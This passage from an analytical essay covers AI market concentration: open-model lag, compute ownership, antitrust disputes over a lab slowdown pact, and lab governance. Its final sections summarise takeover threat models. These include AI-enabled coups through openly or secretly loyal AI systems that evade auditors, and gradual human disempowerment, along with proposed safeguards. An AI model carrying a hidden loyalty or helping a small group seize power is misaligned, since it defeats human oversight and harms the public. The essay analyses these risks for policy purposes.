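Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, up from three months in an earlier estimate. In cybersecurity, it found a gap of six to seven months in October 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the gap at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. The difference may arise because developers tune their models to the public tests, which would make those results understate the gap.

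The same lag in months also means a larger capability gap when progress is faster. If the frontier moves twice as fast, a model three months behind trails by as much as a model six months behind did before. So far, the average gap on Epoch AI's capability index has grown only slightly, from about seven points to eight.

The followers matter commercially, judging by prices. When Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared in October 2026, Artificial Analysis scored it at 55, against 58 for the leader, Claude Opus 5.5. It cost half as much per token as Opus and the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, as the programmer Simon Willison noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). This is only a rough price comparison, because models use different numbers of tokens for the same job. In November, Artificial Analysis scored Claude Fable 5.2 at 65, ten points above Kimi. Buyers still had a good alternative for ordinary work,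 so in Athey and Scott Morton's terms, a firm no longer has to go back to the old method to escape a high fee.

The public comparison may still understate the lead. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Anthropic's published curves include three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026, and 凤凰网 describes the last as markedly more capable than Fable 5.2. The lag behind the labs' best work is therefore at least the 93 days measured against the public frontier. An unreleased model doesn't affect customers, but the lab can use it for research.

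### Who makes and owns the chips

AI models need chips to run even when their weights are free. Krywko reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (2026) that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 in July 2026 because it had run short of computing capacity. Publishing the weights allows other companies to run Kimi K3 on their own machines, but only if they have the necessary hardware.

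Concentration is most obvious in chips. In early 2024, analysts at Wells Fargo estimated that Nvidia controlled 98 percent of the market for data center GPUs, the type of processor most AI companies use. That figure excludes Google's own TPU chips, which are not GPUs. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, Google holds about 25 percent of all AI compute sold since 2022, and three quarters of that is TPUs. The TPUs Google holds therefore make up about 19 percent of the total, which leaves at most 81 percent for Nvidia and other chipmakers.

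Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Chinese companies together owned just over 5 percent. OpenAI and Anthropic owned very little because they rent most of their chips, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented chips as belonging to the company that rents them out.

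Shares of AI compute look different when measured by who uses it instead of who owns it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. The total is probably still under half with xAI and the frontier labs inside Google and Meta included. Recommendation systems, smaller labs and other kinds of AI use much of the rest.

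The two leaders' share of the world's compute is growing, though. If they quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples, a 20 percent share becomes 40 percent in two and a half years and about 80 percent in five. This illustration relies on a short run of data, and yearly spending on AI chips and data centers is already approaching $1 trillion. Compute was already getting more expensive for everyone else by May 2026, when hourly GPU rental prices had risen about 30 percent that year.

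A cloud provider that also sells AI could use its control over computing power to weaken customers that compete with it. In 2024 Korinek and Vipra worried that Microsoft, then OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, could use that position to stifle the company. OpenAI has since signed deals with Amazon and Google, among others. Anthropic rents from Amazon, Google and CoreWeave, and has agreed to rent an entire data center from xAI, a direct competitor, in a deal worth up to $15 billion a year. The biggest customers can make providers compete for their business, but a startup that needs a few thousand chips has much less bargaining power.

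### Retail and the older evidence on computers

Outside the AI industry, the longest record comes from retail. Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987. By 1991 its Retail Link system was automatically generating each store's replenishment orders, and managers at headquarters decided what each store would stock and how much. Mrs. Fields had centralized its baking decisions in much the same way. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig discuss these cases alongside a long decline of small retailers in the United States.

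| US retail | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Four-firm ratio | Under 15% (1970s) | Over 40% (2025) |
| Share of spending at retailers with fewer than 100 employees | Over half (1982) | About a quarter (2017) |
| Share of sales and jobs at single-shop firms | About half (1977) | About a third (2007) |

Across the US private sector, the four-firm concentration ratio (the share of an industry held by its four largest firms) has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s. These figures cover sales and jobs, not managers' authority. Most of the national rise in retail concentration since 1990 came from chains expanding into new areas.

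Several studies connect the trend with information technology. Brynjolfsson, Jin and Wang found that firms with heavier IT investment grew larger, mainly in sales rather than headcount. James Bessen found that large software investments predicted later gains in market share. The timing makes a causal link more plausible, but firms that already plan to expand, such as a chain preparing to open 200 stores, would also buy software before they grow.

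Even proof that older IT increased concentration would not settle what transformative AI will do. Walmart had to build its satellite network, and only a very large company could spread the cost over enough stores, whereas a corner shop can pay for a frontier model by the token. Walmart's Retail Link system sent sales figures to headquarters but could not teach an independent grocer to negotiate with suppliers. A capable AI system might do both. Older IT therefore provides good evidence that headquarters would gain from AI, but hardly any evidence about what shopkeepers would gain. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig concede that past trends may not predict the effects of more powerful AI.

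### Early evidence from generative AI

Studies of generative AI give more support to dispersal, at least among firms entering the market. ICLE's *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets*, a review by a law and economics center that argues against broad new regulation, describes work by Cai and colleagues on business formation around ChatGPT's release. More first-time founders and founders with few resources started companies, and the new firms had smaller founding teams. The OECD found that 31 percent of small and medium-sized businesses in seven countries had adopted generative AI by 2024, and that 83 percent of those adopters reported no change in staffing.

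A market can become more concentrated even as more firms enter it. If a thousand new firms share 1 percent of sales, the combined share of the four largest firms may barely change. Many of the new firms also depend on the same few AI suppliers, and access to investors still matters. In a study of 556 generative AI startups, measures of investor involvement predicted total funding, but IT spending and patents did not.

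There is much less evidence on managers' autonomy. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig left for future research the question of whether AI adoption moves decisions toward the center of a firm. The closest study in the review is an experiment in a large company's customer support department. An AI assistant raised the number of issues workers resolved per hour by 15 percent on average and by 36 percent among the least skilled. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite the same research as an example of AI capturing know-how that used to stay in workers' heads. The assistant also gave the company a copy of what its best workers knew. The number of issues resolved per hour does not indicate whether workers gained or lost any say in how to handle a complaint.

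## Competition law, government action and scenarios of decisive control

The largest cloud companies rent chips to AI labs, own stakes in some of them and sell AI models of their own. Competition law (antitrust law in the US) deals more easily with simpler events, such as one company buying another, than with these overlapping relationships. According to PYMNTS's *Regulators Target the Fine Print Behind AI Power Plays*, a single AI partnership can combine cooperation between rivals, a cloud contract, an equity stake and access to sensitive data. It can also start as a narrow data-sharing deal and grow into joint model development.

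### Deals that stop short of a merger

An exclusive cloud contract gives the supplier power over the lab, but close ties between the two can also help customers. Suppose one company has a monopoly on chips and another has a monopoly on models. A unit of AI service costs $2 to provide, and customers would buy ten units if it were free and one fewer for each dollar charged. If each company adds its own profit margin, the chip owner charges the lab $6, the lab charges customers $8, and customers buy two units. A merged company would charge $6, sell four units and earn a profit of $16, compared with $12 for the two separate companies combined. Korinek and Vipra count this saving among the benefits of vertical integration, the joining of successive stages of production in one firm. The danger is that the merged company refuses to sell chips to other labs that would have pushed the price below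 $6.

A company can also gain a lab's talent without buying the lab. After Microsoft hired most of Inflection AI's staff in 2024, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided that the hiring counted as a merger, and then cleared it. In March 2025 the authority concluded that it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, because Microsoft had not moved from influencing OpenAI to controlling it. Korinek and Vipra want authorities to have stronger powers to stop such deals in advance. By the time a regulator unwinds a takeover, the buyer may already have learned the other company's secrets.

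Labs that sell applications compete with their own customers. A startup might sell a coding assistant built on a lab's model, and the lab might then launch a rival assistant while still setting the price of the model, the startup's largest cost. Labs can also favor some customers over others. OpenAI gave Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley early access to GPT-4, which put them ahead of their competitors. In December 2025 the European Commission opened a related investigation into whether Meta was shutting rival AI assistants out of WhatsApp.

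The law firm WSGR finds few US court decisions that directly address how AI affects antitrust analysis, and expects judges to be cautious about remedies in fast-changing industries. The remedies in the Justice Department's case against Google over internet search fit that expectation. In September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta wrote that generative AI had changed the course of the case. He declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser, but barred it from exclusive distribution contracts for its Gemini assistant as well as for search.

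### Remedies and their costs

Korinek and Vipra match remedies to the forces that could concentrate the market.

| Concern | Possible remedy | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Large companies absorb young rivals | Power to block deals in advance | Hard to tell which startups would have become rivals |
| User data strengthens the leader | Public datasets, mandatory data sharing | Privacy law restricts transfers between firms |
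| Customers stay with the model they know | Common technical standards, services that offer several labs' models for one fee | Customers may still not bother to switch |
| Better internal models speed up the leader's research | Disclosure of research, early access for outsiders, open models | Dangerous knowledge may spread |
| A lab favors its own products or partners | Equal terms for similar customers, as for electricity | A regulator must decide which customers are similar |

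Privacy law can strengthen the leader, because a company that already has the most data doesn't need anyone else's. One compromise is to make large companies keep data in silos, so that a cloud provider cannot train its own models on what its customers store. The EU's Digital Markets Act already imposes such limits on "gatekeepers", its term for very large platforms. But a company normally has to meet the size criteria for three years to count as a gatekeeper, and xAI became one of the top three labs within 17 months of its founding.

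The conflict between competition and safety is harder to resolve. Open models are among the best checks on a leading lab's prices, but nobody can recall a dangerous model after thousands of people have downloaded it. Competition also tempts labs to skimp on safety research. Korinek and Vipra accept that if AI becomes dangerous enough, governments may have to sacrifice some competition.

Liability rules also affect who makes decisions, even when market shares stay the same. Nurses in some US hospitals can override an algorithm's assessment if a doctor approves, but they face penalties if the algorithm turns out to be right. Some therefore follow the algorithm against their own judgment. The software's output usually prevails, even though the nurse formally keeps the right to decide.

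### Utility regulation or patience

The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue that AI has features of a natural monopoly. They suggest that governments consider regulating AI companies' prices and products, funding public alternatives or requiring democratic governance. They want action soon, because an established monopolist would have more power to resist it.

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, reply that matching the best model six months later costs far less than building it first. In the previous section's example, a model costs $1 billion to create and $1 per unit to run, so one lab can supply five billion units for $6 billion. Two labs that each build the model from scratch need $7 billion, but if the second lab can catch up for $100 million, the total is only $6.1 billion. One lab is still slightly cheaper, so this remains a natural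 monopoly strictly speaking, but the extra $100 million is a small cost for having competition.

Goldstein and Salib also argue that user data matters less than it did, because labs now improve models mainly by having them practice in virtual environments. This point is weaker, since labs may learn to apply the same training to feedback from users. Their analysis leaves out chips and cloud computing, where ownership is most concentrated. A reader could accept their case about models and still want utility-style rules for data centers.

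Goldstein and Salib advise doing nothing about the model market for now, even if some market power appears. They argue that profits reward innovation, as patents do, and that price controls could leave customers with worse and more expensive AI in the long run. Athey and Scott Morton's finding that a cap on one fee can raise another is a separate reason for caution. But Goldstein and Salib's argument assumes that faster innovation is desirable, and in 2026 the leading labs themselves began asking for ways to slow down.

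### Can competitors agree to slow down?

In September 2026, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei called for slower AI development and a limited waiver of US antitrust law that would let competing labs discuss safety. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that labs should "pace the frontier" (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). European labs could not get such a waiver, because the EU abolished individual exemptions in 2004.

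On November 30 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further and proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Labs would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improve (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The suggested measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of eight means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if choosing among eight equally likely next words. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on December 4 that this measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Altman and Brockman did not say what the first limit would be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

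Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. They treat a few kinds as illegal per se, whatever the justification, and agreements to limit output are usually among them. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a court could treat a joint pause the same way, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop and release products.

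Courts might not accept safety as a defense even under the rule of reason. An engineers' association once argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks, but a lab's lawyers would have to consider years of litigation and triple damages.

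The legal risk of a pause depends on its design. A lab that pauses alone makes no agreement, but its rivals carry on. Labs could each sign a contract with an independent auditor that tests models and orders pauses. This would be easier to defend than a formal pact among the labs, which is the riskiest design. The inspections and penalties that would make a pact effective would also help to prove that an agreement exists. Altman and Brockman's proposal has the same problem, since adding the missing enforcement rules would make it more credible but also increase its legal risk.

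In *Buist v. Anthropic*, filed in California on September 18, 2026, four subscribers to AI services allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs rely on public statements and press reports and do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. They also argue that Amodei's request for a waiver shows the companies knew the legal risk. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) notes that by October 3 the court had not certified a class, the step that would let the four represent other subscribers.

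Few in government support the labs' request for an antitrust exemption. Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chair Andrew Ferguson doubted their sincerity, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The Trump administration later called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026) call it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

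A shared limit could reduce concentration or increase it. If it held back only the leaders, open-weight developers a few months behind would catch up. But it would protect the leading labs if every newcomer had to prove its safeguards to a body those labs controlled. The effect therefore depends as much on who judges the evidence as on where the limit is set.

Labs could cooperate on safety without a general exemption from antitrust law. The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the dispute suggests. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, has asked the FTC and the Justice Department to define safe harbors (kinds of cooperation they will not challenge) in their new guidelines on collaboration. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a law requiring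 labs to stop at certain thresholds, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy, but he does not expect Congress to pass one soon.

People who supply AI companies with information face a similar legal obstacle. Information is easy to copy, so a single writer or researcher has little bargaining power. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) proposes that information producers negotiate together over the use of their work. Setting a common price for training data would also require an agreement among competitors, so this paper too calls for safe harbors. Collective bargaining would shift some money and control away from AI companies, though higher data prices could hurt small labs more than rich ones.

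### From market power to political power

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe three ways in which economic concentration can turn into political power. The most familiar is lobbying. Suppose a rule would earn an industry $1 billion and cost each of 300 million people $5. The public would lose more than the industry gained, but hardly anyone will campaign over $5. If the industry consists of a hundred equal firms, each gains $10 million and may leave the lobbying to the others. A monopolist gains the whole $1 billion, so it has a strong incentive to pay for the campaign itself.

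Control of information is a concern more specific to AI. Like a dominant cement company, an AI company can lobby, but it also increasingly chooses what voters read, because its systems search, summarize and select the news. Small choices about which sources an assistant uses could affect millions of people in the same way, even if nobody intends to manipulate them.

The slowest effect works through education. If AI lowers the reward for learning a skill, fewer people may learn it. Educated populations tend to take part in politics more and to have more stable democracies, so the effect could harm democracy as well as wages. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig treat this as an open empirical question.

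Drago and Laine, in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), apply similar reasoning to governments and companies, comparing AI to oil. A state that lives on oil revenue needs its citizens' work and taxes less, so it has less reason to educate or listen to them. AI could put many states in that position. Norway is an obvious counterexample, since it became rich from oil and remained a democracy, but it had strong democratic institutions before it found the oil, and its people still do most of the country's work.

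### Who can overrule a lab

Anthropic is an example of how far control of a company can differ from ownership. According to Fortune (October 2026), a trust elects a majority of the company's board, and its trustees may not directly hold company stock. Through a holding company, the seven co-founders hold a single share that carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything else. They lose this control once the number of founders in the holding company has been below three for 90 days. Public shareholders therefore have almost no say. The trust may protect the company's mission from investors' demands for profit, but neither customers nor voters choose the trustees.

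Majority voting control did not protect Anthropic from US government intervention. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to withdraw its two most advanced models. For 19 days, until the models returned on July 1, officials decided whether anyone could use them. Lawfare (October 2026) described the government's approach as a licensing system in practice, although a presidential order that month had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

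Governments can also use access to chips to control foreign labs. Since November 19, 2026, a US rule has required licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (November 2026). Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses such access entirely, according to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times (November 2026). Because Moonshot's open-weight models give customers an alternative to the leading US labs, a rule meant to limit China's power could also increase the market power of those labs.

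### When one country outgrows the rest

Some researchers worry about decisive control, a position so strong that no rival, public or institution can check whoever holds it. Their scenarios are conditional arguments about future AI rather than observations, and each can be tested by asking what would have to be true for it to happen.

Davidson of the research organization Forethought, in *Could One Country Outgrow the Rest of the World?* (2025), considers a route that requires no conquest. Suppose a country produces 25 percent of world output and grows 30 percent a year, while the rest of the world grows 3 percent. The country starts with a third as much output as everyone else combined, and the ratio after t years is

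(1/3) × (1.30/1.03)^t.

The country's share of world output passes 50 percent after about 4.7 years and 90 percent after about 14. These results depend heavily on how long the rest of the world takes to adopt the technology. The table shows what happens if everyone else also starts growing 30 percent a year after a delay.

| Delay before the rest catches up in growth | Leader's lasting share of world output |
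|---|---|
| 1 year | 30% |
| 2 years | 35% |
| 5 years | 52% |
| 10 years | 77% |

The best open-weight models have recently been months behind the public frontier. If factories and robots spread as quickly as models, the leader would gain only a few percentage points. But factories and robots might spread more slowly, because a country can download a model in an afternoon but needs years to build power plants and chip factories.

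A short delay matters more if growth keeps accelerating. An economy with a one-year lead is 1.3 times as large as its follower when growth is 30 percent a year, twice as large when output doubles every year, and ten times as large when output grows tenfold every year. A leader could therefore pull away even if its rivals copied everything exactly one year later.

Several other conditions must also hold:

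- Fast growth continues for years without running short of energy, materials or customers. China's economy grew about 10 percent a year for three decades, and no large economy has sustained 30 percent.
- Trade does not spread much of the gain, even though the leader probably needs other countries' minerals and equipment.
- Rivals do not band together, cut off supplies or attack while they still can.
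- Output can be turned into control. A poor country with nuclear weapons can still deter a much richer one.
- Someone inside the leading country can direct its wealth. If millions of firms and voters share it, the country dominates the world economy but no single person or group has decisive control.

### Coups and gradual loss of control

A small group might be able to seize power without decades of growth. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, also at Forethought, argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that rulers have always needed many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and these people can refuse. AI systems that replace them might obey whoever controls the systems. Leaders could make the systems openly loyal to them, developers could build in a secret loyalty, or a few people could keep the most powerful systems from everyone else.

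This scenario could happen even if the technology spread beyond one country, but only if a government or army handed over much of its work to AI. The plotters would also have to get past auditors and any other AI systems that could oppose them. Davidson and colleagues recommend rules against helping anyone seize power illegally, audits for hidden loyalties and wider access to advanced systems, though wider access also gives more people tools they could use for attacks.

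Humans could also lose control without anyone seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states have served people partly because they needed people to take part. As AI takes over people's roles, ordinary people could lose influence over all three, and losing influence over one could make it harder to keep influence over the others. For instance, companies that earn more by replacing workers could use the money to lobby against laws that protect workers.

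Showing that people delegate work to AI is not enough to show that they will lose control permanently. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that people may still have decision rights, replacements for the AI and institutions that can change the arrangement. Disempowerment becomes permanent only when people have no realistic way to regain control. A parliament that lets AI draft its budgets can take the work back if it still employs people who know how to draft them, has another system to check the figures and can enforce its decision.
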